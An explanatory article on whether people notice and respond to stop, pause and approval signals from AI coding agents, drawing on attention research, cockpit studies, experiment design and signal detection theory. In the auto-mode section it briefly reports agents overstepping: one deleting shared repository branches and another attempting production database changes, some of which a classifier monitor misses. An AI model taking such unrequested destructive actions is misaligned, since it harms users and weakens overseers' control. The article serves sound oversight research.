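# Whether people notice and respond to stop and pause signals from AI systems

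## What counts as a stop or pause signal, and what must happen for it to work?

A stop or pause signal is anything an AI system shows or does to tell a person that work has halted, should halt, or can be halted. These signals matter most with AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out a task in many steps. Agents run commands and change files as they go, often while the person who set the task is busy with something else, and the signal gives that person a chance to step in. Whether they do depends on things like where they are looking and how many similar messages they have already dismissed.

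Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a programmer's computer, including `rm -rf ~`, which erases the programmer's entire home directory. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deletion commands before running them. In an ordinary terminal session, if it recognises the target as a critical location, such as the home directory or the root of the disk, it halts and deletes nothing until the user approves, even if the user has set a rule that allows deletions. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt shows the command, a short description and the question "Do you want to proceed?", with the options Yes, No and often a way to skip the question next time.

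### Kinds of signal

An *approval request* is a prompt at which the agent waits until a person allows or refuses its next action. The request can cover a single command or much more. Google's coding agent Jules presents a whole plan for approval before it writes any code, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock Agents distinguish plain confirmation from what Amazon calls return of control, in which the operator changes the details of an action or adds missing information before it runs. Making those changes without thinking is harder than clicking yes without thinking.

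An *interrupting alert* blocks the person's own work until they answer it. For example, Claude Code has a mode that switches off nearly all permission checks, and the first time someone starts a session with that mode enabled, they must accept responsibility for what follows in a full-screen warning. The program exits if they decline and skips the warning in later sessions if they accept. An approval request, by contrast, stops the agent's work, but the user may still be writing an email in another window. Many real prompts block both the agent and the user.

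A *persistent indicator* stays in view without interrupting the user. Claude Code's status bar shows the label "manual mode on" when the program asks before most actions, and "auto mode on" when a second AI model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. A two-key shortcut cycles through the modes, and Claude Code doesn't ask for confirmation when it enters auto mode, so a user who switches by accident has to rely on the label to notice. Recent versions start in auto mode by default, and after a one-time notice, the label remains as the reminder that a model is reviewing actions.

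A *stop control* is a button, key or command that a person uses to halt the system. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, analysed 22 agent systems and identified two such mechanisms: interrupting the agent, and taking over the task from it, as users of OpenAI's browser agent Operator could. A stop control shows only that work *can* be halted, so the person has to work out when it should be. Feng and colleagues add that much depends on whether the agent then aborts at once or finishes its current step, and on what happens to the actions it has already taken.

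A stop doesn't have to end the job. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a self-parking car. The driver might pause it while small children walk past, take the wheel to keep it off the soil around a tree, or tell it to change direction a little earlier than usual. In each case the automatic system resumes afterwards, which it can't do after an emergency stop. If the only option is to discard an hour's work, someone with a vague suspicion may well hesitate to intervene.

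Finally, break reminders are meant to get the person to pause. For example, a chatbot might suggest after a long conversation that the user rest for a while.

### What happens if nobody answers

Designers have to decide what the system does when it gets no response, and this decision largely fixes the price of a missed signal.

In its manual mode, Claude Code waits for the user to respond, so a programmer may come back from lunch to find that the agent stopped five minutes after they left. With Google's Jules, a timer eventually approves the plan if the user navigates away from it, and Google tells users in its guide that there is "no need to babysit". A user who misses the request may therefore find that Jules has built something from a plan nobody read. That may be tolerable for Jules, which works on a copy of the code in a virtual machine, so a bad plan mostly wastes effort. Automatic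 approval would be a poor rule for an agent with access to live systems. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from Anthropic's internal log, including an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction and another that attempted changes to a production database.

A middle course is to treat silence as a refusal and carry on with other work. In auto mode, Claude Code's prompt for a critical deletion has a two-minute countdown, which the user can stop by pressing any key. If the countdown runs out, Claude Code denies the command and points the agent to an alternative. After three unanswered prompts, it stops showing them and refuses these deletions until the user sends a new message. The files are kept, and the agent can continue working.

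But treating a timeout as a refusal is safe only when refusing is the more cautious choice. That is true for deletions, but not for requests to plan first. In a thread titled *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, on the user forum of Cursor, another coding tool, a user complained about the agent's requests to switch into a planning mode before touching any code. Those requests expire after 15 seconds. If one expires while the user is in another window, the software reports to the agent that the user rejected the switch, though the user never clicked anything.

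Halting also doesn't help when a person approves a request without reading it. A user who says yes to `rm -rf ~` out of habit loses their home directory, even though the agent stopped to ask. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to often approving requests without much thought because of the rush to deliver something. Anthropic gives this loss of attention as a reason for building auto mode, noting that users accept 93% of manual prompts. In auto mode, the agent mostly keeps going unless a person or a classifier stops it. The classifier blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the program goes back to asking the user.

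### From display to action

For a signal to protect anyone, five things have to happen in order: the system shows the signal, the signal comes into the person's view, and the person notices it, understands it, and acts on it in time.

A pause signal can fail because it never appears. Claude Code's check for critical deletions covers two deletion commands, and Anthropic warns that it can miss some uses of them and that other commands can delete the same folders. In those cases, there may be no prompt. The Cursor requests fail at the next step, because they appear in a window the user isn't looking at.

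People may not notice a signal even when it is in view. Some agents have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise directly while the agent is on a sensitive site such as a bank's, but Feng and colleagues caution that people who are supposed to be watching can become complacent or distracted.

Understanding is the easiest step for an observer to take for granted, because people who have misunderstood often look busy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied how 36 participants oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied a lot. The participants were checking an agent's work rather than answering a warning, but the same thing could plausibly happen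 at a prompt. A user could read the command, recognise the words and still not see which folder it will empty.

People also need enough time to act. Herrmann says an interface should let people perceive the process selectively, see which steps they could take, and start an intervention easily and quickly. If they have only 15 seconds to intervene, someone who needs 20 seconds to find the right control will be too late, even if they understand the problem perfectly.

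An invented example shows how quickly the losses add up. Suppose a system always displays its signal, the signal is in the person's view 0.9 of the time, people notice half of those in view, understand 0.8 of those they notice, and act in time on half of those they understand. Then

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.18

Out of 100 signals, 90 are in view, 45 are noticed, 36 are understood and 18 lead to action. No step loses more than half of the signals that reach it, but together the steps lose 82. Putting every signal in view would raise the number that lead to action only to 20. If people noticed 90% of the signals in view instead of half, about 32 would lead to action.

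Each of these numbers has to be a share of the cases that passed the previous step. If researchers ask people to look at a warning and 80% can explain it, this doesn't establish that 80% of those who glimpse it mid-task would understand it. A count of clicks alone gives the 18 but doesn't show at which step each of the other 82 dropped out.

What happens after those 82 signals depends on the agent's default. If the agent carries on unless someone stops it, the action goes through in all 82 cases. If it halts until someone answers, it waits in the 55 cases where nobody noticed the signal, and the answers that came too late in the 18 cases where people understood it would now be in time. In the other 9 cases, people noticed the signal but misunderstood it, so they could still wrongly approve the action.

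### Hits, misses and false alarms

The cases so far have all involved real danger, but usually the danger isn't real, and a person who stops everything is no more useful than one who stops nothing. A *hit* is acting on a real danger, a *miss* is failing to act on one, and a *false alarm* is acting when there is none. For an approval request, refusing a dangerous command is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm, so someone who approves everything has no false alarms but also no hits.

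The *base rate* is the share of cases in which the danger is real. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a high approval rate reflects good judgement or inattention, because approving is correct whenever the request is harmless.

The terms "false alarm" and "miss" also apply to the system that raises the signal. Anthropic tested its auto mode classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions (its false alarm rate) and let through 17% of the overstepping ones (its miss rate). The miss rate is based on only about nine missed cases. It could also be higher in practice, because the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangers nobody spotted.

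As an illustration, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the classifier would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. Only one block in six would be justified, even though the false alarm rate is low. If one action in 100 were dangerous, two in three of the same classifier's blocks would be justified. Anthropic's system also has a fast first-stage filter, which on its own misses fewer dangerous actions (6.6%) but blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. At one dangerous action in 1,000, using that filter alone would produce about 850 false alarms for every 9 dangerous actions caught, which would give anyone who had to answer them all good reason to stop reading them.

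*Compliance* means acting when a signal comes, and *reliance* means not checking while no signal comes. False alarms give people reason to comply less, and misses give them reason to rely less. But users see every false alarm and don't learn of a miss until someone finds the damage, so they can grow impatient with the prompts and overconfident when there are none.

More compliance or reliance isn't automatically better. Herrmann notes that when factories first install AI that predicts equipment failures, it often raises false alarms, and obeying every one would lead to many unnecessary repairs. He describes a plant operator who deliberately ignores a warning about a pump, with a spare ready, to find out how far she can trust the predictions. Her non-compliance is sensible. Reliance is also useful, since people delegate work so that they can rely on the system to do it. It becomes a problem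 when people rely on the system more than is warranted, which is why Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of review on sensitive operations.

### What EU law presumes

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply systems classed as high-risk in a form that lets the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to monitor the system, detect anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

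The article thus covers most of the chain, but only in terms of what people are able to do. It doesn't set a figure for how often an overseer must notice a malfunction or how fast they must react. A provider could install a working button and still have the 0.18 system from the example above.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. Under the 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems tied to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. High-risk systems already on the market by the new dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A coding agent like the one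 in the opening example would fall under Article 14 only if its use made it high-risk.

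## Why do people miss alerts that are in plain view?

People see fine detail only in a small area around the point where they are looking, so they have to keep moving their eyes to monitor a whole screen. They also notice only a little of what reaches their eyes and ears, mostly what relates to their current task. They can therefore miss a signal because they never look at it, or because they look at it while thinking about something else.

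### Looking without noticing

*Inattentional blindness* means failing to perceive something visible but unexpected because attention is elsewhere. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed 192 observers a 75-second video of three players in white and three in black passing basketballs. Each observer counted one team's passes, either in total or separately for bounced and aerial passes. About 45 seconds in, a woman carrying an open umbrella or wearing a gorilla suit took five seconds to walk through the middle of the game. The experimenters then asked each observer a series of questions, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen.

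Of the 192 observers, 46% missed her. Some of the videos showed the players as transparent, overlapping figures, as earlier experiments had done, which made everything harder to see. But 33% of those who watched an ordinary video also missed her. Keeping two counts instead of one raised the share who missed her from 36% to 55%.

Observers were also more likely to notice the gorilla, which was black, if they followed the black team (58%) rather than the white team (27%). People seem to notice an unexpected thing more readily if it resembles what they are attending to, although Simons and Chabris point out that people may instead notice it because it differs from what they are ignoring. Either way, a bright red badge that is easy to find when someone looks for it may be much less noticeable to someone who isn't looking. In an experiment described in Lumen Learning's *Failures of Awareness*,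 people who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones in a computer window could miss even an item unlike any other on the screen.

People who fail to report an unexpected event probably don't see it and then forget it before anyone asks. In an older experiment that Simons and Chabris review, Becklen and Cervone (1983) stopped a similar video while the umbrella woman was still halfway across the court, so that she was in the last image people saw. If people were forgetting her, asking sooner should have led more of them to report her, but only 7% did, compared with 35% of those who watched to the end.

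Mack and Rock separated attention from the direction of gaze more directly. Their participants judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and on the fourth trial an unexpected object appeared with the cross. When people were looking straight at the cross and the object appeared slightly to one side, about 25% missed the object. When the cross was off to the side and the object appeared exactly where they were looking, about 75% missed it. The participants had apparently moved their attention to the cross without moving their eyes. A programmer puzzling over an error message could similarly look straight at a status bar without noticing what it shows.

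*Change blindness* is a failure to notice that something differs from one view to the next. In one experiment that Simons and Chabris describe, people were giving directions to an experimenter when others carried a door between them, and a different person took the experimenter's place. Many did not notice the switch. Normally a change produces a flicker or a movement that draws the eye. Someone looking elsewhere at that moment has to compare the new view with their memory of the old one, which may not include the detail that changed. Users can therefore miss a change in a persistent indicator. If a label switches from "manual mode on" to "auto mode on" while the user is reading another window, the screen looks normal when they come back.

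Airline pilots rely on similar short labels on the main flight display to see which of the many autopilot and autothrottle modes are active. On Boeing aircraft, a green box appears briefly around a label when it changes, to draw the pilot's attention. Yet Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found that experienced Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator often failed to notice when the automation changed mode by itself.

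### Predicting where people look

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, describe a model called SEEV, after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. It gives each place in view a score for how strongly it attracts the eyes. The terms simply add up, with effort counting against a place:

attraction = (a × salience) − (b × effort) + (c × expectancy) + (d × value)

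*Salience* is mainly how strongly a place contrasts with its background. *Effort* is the work of moving attention there, which grows with distance. *Expectancy* is how often the person expects something to happen there, so people look more often at a display that changes constantly than at one that rarely changes. *Value* is the priority of a task multiplied by how relevant the place is to that task. The weights a, b, c and d set how much each term counts.

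Suppose a user is editing a document while an agent works in the background. The agent can signal a problem with a small badge at the edge of the screen or a dialog over the document. In this invented example, salience and effort each have a weight of 1, expectancy and value each have a weight of 2, and each term runs from 0 to 1.

| Place | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
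| Document | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Badge at the edge | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dialog over the document | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

For the badge, the sum is 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.2. Dividing a place's score by the total for everything in view gives its share of the user's looks. If only the document and the badge are in view, the badge gets 0.2 out of 4.1, or about 5%. With the dialog in place of the badge, the dialog gets 1.7 out of 5.6, or about 30%. The user expects equally little from both and cares equally about their content, so the whole difference comes from salience and effort. In practice, the dialog would get an even larger share, because it covers part of the document.

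Wickens and colleagues report that the model accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how pilots of small aircraft divided their looking time between areas, and for 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator.

### Predicting what people notice

A share of looks is an average over a long stretch, so it doesn't show whether someone will notice a particular event. An extension of SEEV called N-SEEV (the N stands for noticing) simulates this. A simulated eye moves around the cockpit as SEEV predicts, and at some point an event appears with its own salience, expectancy and value. The program records how long the eye takes to reach it. The eye starts from a different place each time, so Wickens and colleagues run the simulation 1,000 times to get a distribution of noticing times. A run counts as a miss if the eye doesn't reach the event within 7.5 seconds.

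The simulated eye makes two fixations a second, so an event gets 15 chances. A simplified calculation shows what this means for the badge and the dialog. If each look had an independent 5% chance of landing on the badge, the chance of missing it 15 times in a row would be

0.95^15 ≈ 0.46

For the dialog, the same calculation puts the chance of a miss at 0.70^15, or about 0.5%. Moving the badge closer to the text, which lowers its effort from 0.8 to 0.3, would raise its share of looks to about 15% and cut the chance of a miss from 46% to 9%. The inputs are invented, so these figures don't estimate real miss rates, but the example shows why a modest change in position can matter so much for a signal that people rarely look at.

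The 7.5-second limit is a weak point in the model. Wickens and colleagues say their only firm basis for it was that it gave the best fit to the data. It also makes more sense for a brief event than for a label that stays on the screen for hours. The model also counts looking at the right place as noticing, although three quarters of Mack and Rock's participants missed an object exactly where they were looking.

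To test the model, Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 sets of results from flight simulators in which pilots met something unexpected, such as a vehicle on the runway or a warning light. They compared the model's predictions with the observed miss rates under six conditions. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rates, four were within 7, and the correlation was 0.73. But with only six points, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in ten, and the researchers had chosen conditions that made a clear difference. They say that such models can often identify a poor layout but may not find the best one, which seems about right.

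### What pilots miss

Across the simulator studies, pilots missed 32% of the unexpected events. Expectation made a large difference for events outside the window, where pilots missed 50% if the event was the first surprise of the experiment and 23% if something else had already gone wrong. For events on the instrument panel, the rate was 41% in both cases. Wickens and colleagues were surprised by this and suspect that the studies differed in other ways. Still, a computer screen is more like the instrument panel than the view outside, so one earlier surprise may not be enough to make a user watch the indicators.

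Expecting one kind of surprise doesn't necessarily help people notice another. In Smithsonian Magazine's *But did you see the gorilla*, Simons describes a 2010 sequel he made for viewers who already knew about the gorilla. They watched for it so intently that they missed other unexpected events. Someone who has learned to watch for deletion prompts may be no better at spotting a changed mode label.

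*Attentional tunnelling* happens when a person concentrates on one source of information for so long that they neglect the others. Some cockpits have a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route as a path for the pilot to fly along. It makes steering easier but also holds the pilot's gaze. Wickens and colleagues found that pilots in simulator flights missed 55% of surprising events outside the window with the display and 33% without it. A user engrossed in watching an agent's output scroll past could miss an alert in the same way.

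Pilots can still miss events when information is brought into their line of sight. A head-up display projects flight data onto a transparent screen in front of the windshield, so the pilot barely has to move their eyes to see outside. Yet in the pooled studies, pilots with a head-up display missed 36% of outside events, and pilots without one missed 27%. The studies differed in other respects, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people may stop noticing what is around an alert when it is placed on top of their work.

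Sarter and colleagues recorded the eye movements of their Boeing 747-400 pilots to find out why pilots lose track of what the automation is doing. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers, who flew only that aircraft, each flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with an experimenter as the second pilot. Air traffic control changed the pilots' instructions along the way. At three points, the experimenters put a false mode label on the display to see whether the pilot would notice. After the flight, they tested the pilots' understanding of the automation.

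During the cruise, the experimenters also put the plane in a mode that would keep it from descending at the planned point. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that 4 of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, 9 looked at the label for the wrong mode and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose planes failed to descend were surprised and couldn't explain why.

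Those nine pilots may have looked at the label without taking it in, or they may have read it and not known what it implied. Eye movements alone can't show which happened. A more conspicuous label would help with the first problem, while the second would call for a clearer label or better training. The study found evidence of both. The pilots checked basics such as speed and altitude far more than the mode labels, and had gaps in their knowledge of what the modes do.

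Even a pilot who reads an indicator correctly may have no reason to question it. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) gives the example of a pilot who enters a pressure of 30.22 into the altimeter instead of 29.22. The plane is then about 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter shows. The wrong number looks as ordinary as the right one, so a pilot is likely to catch the mistake only if they have worked out beforehand roughly what the number should be. Similarly, a user can recognize "auto mode on" as a warning only if they remember choosing manual mode.

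### Alarms that nobody hears

People can hear an alarm wherever they are looking, and an interruption with sound is generally better at drawing someone away from a task than a purely visual one. But people absorbed in something else can fail to hear a clearly audible sound, which is called *inattentional deafness*. In listening experiments of the 1950s and 1960s, people heard a different message in each ear and followed only one. Simons and Chabris note that little of the other message reached awareness, although some particularly meaningful things did.

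Cockpit recordings suggest that people can miss even an alarm designed to save their lives. Mumaw and Billman describe several crashes in which a pilot, probably disoriented, pushed the nose down and kept it there until the plane hit the ground. The warning system was calling out "terrain, terrain", in some cases for as long as ten seconds, but the pilot's control inputs didn't change. Accidents are weaker evidence than experiments here, because a pilot who hears the warning but trusts a false sense of which way is up might act exactly like one who never hears it.

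### What makes a signal easier to notice

The green box is a sensible cue, but it might work well in an empty test display and badly in a cockpit because of clutter, layout and how strongly the change stands out. Nikolic, Orr and Sarter (2004) varied all three when they tested whether people noticed simulated changes to mode labels. A new item attracts less attention when its colour is close to that of the background or when other things are moving nearby.

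People detect movement at the edge of their vision better than they detect colour or shape, so a pulsing badge should be easier to notice than one that only turns red when someone is looking elsewhere. But many coding agents fill the screen with scrolling text and spinning progress symbols while they work, and a pulsing badge stands out less next to those. Stopping the other movement when the agent needs attention might work better, though none of the cockpit studies tested this.

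Placing the signal close to the work reduces the effort of looking, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice. People missed the gorilla even though it walked through the group of players they were watching. Workload also matters, and designers of stop signals can't do much about it. When Wickens and colleagues used N-SEEV to simulate pilots monitoring a display of nearby traffic, it predicted that they would miss 52% of surprising events outside the window. The figure rose to 83% when the simulated pilots also had to deal with an engine failure. These are predictions, not observations, but observers in the gorilla experiment also noticed less when they had to keep two counts. The worst time for an agent to raise its most important alert is probably while the user is handling another problem.

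### From the cockpit to the desk

People at a computer could miss more alerts than pilots do, because a pilot's job is to watch the aircraft, whereas many people use an agent so that they can do something else. The agent's indicators then have low value and low expectancy in SEEV's terms, on top of any problem with their design. The simulator studies might also overstate how well pilots notice alerts, because people who know they are in an experiment may be more alert than usual.

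Pilots' training may be less of an advantage than it appears. Mumaw and colleagues write that they have yet to hear a pilot say that anyone taught them the best way to monitor a modern flight deck. Pilots do have years of experience with the same displays, and they still miss things. Almost all of the observers in the gorilla experiment were undergraduates, so the basic failure doesn't depend on anything special about flying.

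In other respects, computer users have it easier than pilots. A cockpit has far more displays than a typical desktop and, more importantly, a pilot can't pause the plane to look around. Wickens and colleagues considered including accident reports in their analysis, but in nearly all of the most relevant ones the pilots had eventually detected the problem, so there were hardly any outright misses to count. Those pilots noticed too late to prevent an accident, whereas an agent that halts and waits for approval lets the user notice late without such harm. The cockpit findings apply much more directly to an indicator that changes while the agent keeps working, because the user has to notice it before the damage is done.

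The 32% figure from the simulators is not a reliable estimate of how often people would miss a status bar. It averages results for runway obstructions, engine failures and warning lights, and the rates varied from 20% while taxiing to 47% in cruise and 50% on departure, though the departure figure comes from a single study of eight pilots. The direction of the effects is more likely to apply. Both the pilots and the undergraduates missed more when another task held their attention, and someone writing an email while an agent edits their files would probably do the same.

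## How can an experiment show whether a stop signal is seen and used?

Most people who are asked to watch for a signal will probably see it, but that shows only that the signal is visible. In daily use, nobody tells people when a signal is coming, so an experiment has to keep them busy with another task, show the signal unannounced, and then find out what they saw and did.

### Planting the event

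Most laptops have a small light beside the webcam that comes on when the camera records. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested whether people notice when the light comes on unexpectedly. They advertised on Craigslist for a study of how people perform tasks on a laptop, and seated the 98 participants so that they couldn't see each other's screens.

The participants first filled in a personality questionnaire, which was only meant to settle them in. They then did a *cover task*, which occupies people while the real test takes place. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read a passage, write an essay, play a number game or watch a talk. At a random moment after the first five minutes, the webcam recorded for ten seconds and its light came on. The researchers repeated this planted event later, while participants worked on a short paper test.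 Participants then answered a survey about what they had noticed. Finally, in the *debriefing*, the researchers explained the study's real purpose.

The cover task has to be demanding, because a bored participant will inspect the laptop. Portnoff and colleagues told the readers and viewers to expect questions afterwards, which gave them a reason to concentrate. The light should also come on at a random moment. If it always came on just as a task began, the result would apply only to people who are starting a task.

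With an AI agent, the planted event could be a dangerous approval request or a wrong step. Researchers can show everyone the same recording, since a live agent might behave differently for each person. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people oversaw recordings of OpenAI's Operator on mock websites, each with one manipulative feature, such as a pre-ticked box. They could pause the video as if the agent had asked for confirmation, approve by letting it continue, or object by skipping the task. However, pausing a video doesn't change what the agent does, so participants may take the decision less seriously.

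Participants must not know what the experiment measures, because people look more often at a place where they expect something to happen. Some studies of agents don't need this secrecy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large tech firm imagined coming back to a finished agent run and judged whether its answer was correct. This is a reasonable way to compare displays of an agent's work, but the participants knew they were there to judge, so their scores can't show whether they would have checked the answer without being asked.

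### Only one surprise per person

People who have seen a planted event, or answered a question about one, start to watch for the next. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues therefore tested each of their 25,000 participants only once in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025). In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), each of the 1,053 paid testers likewise saw only one dangerous request.

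*Looks Fine to Me* shows how much results can change in a later round. Programmers completed three tasks with a coding agent, saw their results, and then completed three more. One task in each round contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 such defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the combined rate of 39% would still not describe either unsuspecting or alerted users.

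Later events can still help check whether the signal is visible enough. Researchers sometimes repeat the event after telling participants to drop the cover task and just watch. If many people still miss it, the signal may be too faint. Some researchers also exclude anyone who fails this check, but Nartker and colleagues cite the objection that this can make inattentional blindness look rarer than it is.

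### Four ways to measure noticing

Portnoff and colleagues measured noticing in three ways. They asked participants whether anything unexpected had happened, then had them pick what had happened from a list, and checked the webcam recordings to see who had looked at the camera.

| Task | Mentioned the light unprompted | Picked the light from a list | Looked at the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 46% | 54% | 63% |
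| Essay | 25% | 36% | 41% |
| Game | 25% | 45% | 56% |
| Video | 9% | 45% | 36% |
| All computer tasks | 28% | 45% | 49% |
| Paper test | 0% | 5% | 4% |

An *unprompted report* is an answer to an open question that doesn't reveal the signal. It probably misses some people who noticed. Only 2 of the 22 people who watched the video mentioned the light, while 10 picked it from the list. Some may have seen it but not thought it worth mentioning. The result also depends on how researchers score vague answers. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) counted "unsure" as well as "yes" when they asked whether an agent's output had seemed unusual.

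People may also deny having noticed something because they aren't certain, or because they worry that admitting it would make them look as if they had neglected the task. Nartker and colleagues found evidence of this reluctance. Their first experiment used Mack and Rock's cross task, with a red line at one side of the screen as the unexpected object, and 29% of people said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who said they had noticed nothing, 64% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This would happen if about a quarter of them knew the side and the rest guessed, though Nartker and colleagues think awareness comes in degrees.

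Some of the people who "missed" the gorilla may therefore have had a faint impression of it. This matters less for stop signals, because an impression too faint to report is unlikely to make anyone act.

*Prompted recall*, such as picking from a list, helps people remember but also lets them guess. A list should therefore contain decoys, which are events that never happened. Portnoff and colleagues included a flickering screen and a change of desktop background. If 45% of people picked the real signal and 10% picked a decoy, a common correction for guessing would be

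(0.45 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.39

so about 39% really noticed. But the decoy has to be as believable as the signal. Few people will falsely remember that their computer restarted, so a second indicator light that never came on would be a better test.

A comparison group without the signal can also reveal guessing. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators* (2023), Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues had 122 Android users do tasks in simulated phone apps, with or without the coloured dot that shows when an app is using the camera or microphone. Someone who has just taken a photo knows that the camera was on, even if they didn't see a dot. Without the comparison group, the researchers would have attributed that knowledge to the dot.

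*Gaze* shows where people look without relying on their memory. But people can look at a signal without taking it in, as some of the Boeing 747 pilots may have done with the label for the wrong mode. They may also look towards it by chance. Portnoff and colleagues had no footage from when the light was off, so they couldn't tell how often participants looked at the camera anyway. Gaze can also miss people who noticed the signal. Of the 22 video watchers, 10 picked the light from the list but only 8 had looked at the camera, so at least 2 either saw it from the corner of their eye or guessed.

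General measures of eye movement are harder to interpret. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people's eyes paused less often on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect (147 times a minute, compared with 167 where they didn't). But among people who fixed one defect and missed another, their eyes paused more often on the task where they fixed it.

*Behaviour* is the measure closest to a stop signal's purpose, since it shows whether the person refused the request or stopped the agent, but it doesn't show why. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people avoided 10 of the 16 manipulative features more often when overseeing an agent than when working alone, and 2 less often. Yet they said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of the overseen tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. They often ended the task because the agent did something else unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions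 without scrolling through them. Someone may also see a warning and deliberately carry on, so carrying on doesn't show that they missed it.

Using several measures makes sense because each can go wrong in a different way. Researchers can record behaviour and gaze during the task, then ask the open question, and only then show the list. They should then ask what the signal meant. Of the 44 people who picked the webcam light from the list, 20 didn't also pick "the webcam began recording", so they may not have understood what the light meant.

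### Why harmless requests count too

A high hit rate alone doesn't show that people can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, because someone who refuses every request also catches every dangerous one. Every website in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* contained a manipulative feature, so there were no clean websites on which to measure how often people ended a task for no good reason.

The harmless requests also need to look about as unusual as the dangerous ones. If the only deletion in an experiment is the dangerous one, people can catch it by refusing anything that mentions deleting. A better comparison for a command that erases the home directory would be one that erases a temporary folder the agent has just created.

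*Signal detection theory* combines the two rates. It assumes that each request gives a person some impression of danger, and that they refuse when the impression is strong enough. Dangerous requests usually make a stronger impression than harmless ones, but the impressions vary, so the two kinds overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the average impressions are. The *criterion*, c, measures how strong an impression has to be before the person refuses. The formulas are

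d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the person refuses dangerous and harmless requests equally often. The value of c is positive if they lean towards approving and negative if they lean towards refusing.

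Suppose researchers test three designs for an approval request, with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests. The figures are invented.

| Design | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 10% | 75% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Red border | 90% | 40% | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Shows which files would go | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.56 | 0 |

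For the plain design, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. People catch many more dangerous requests with the red border, but d′ is the same, so the border has only made them more willing to refuse. The list of files helps them tell dangerous requests from safe ones.

The plain and red designs also produce the same share of correct decisions, so a single accuracy score can mislead. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues this about AI tools that support people's decisions. If 10 in 1,000 requests were dangerous in real use, people would catch 9 of them with the red border and 6 with the plain design, but they would also refuse 396 harmless requests with the red border, compared with 99 with the plain design.

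Researchers can use the same method to test competing explanations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to language models that check recommendations, and describes two ways a longer account of the steps behind a recommendation could affect the checker. The account might be so convincing that errors become harder to spot, which would lower d′. Or the extra steps might raise more doubts, which would shift c towards rejection. If the checker caught fewer errors, the count alone couldn't show whether it had become less sensitive to them or less willing to reject recommendations.

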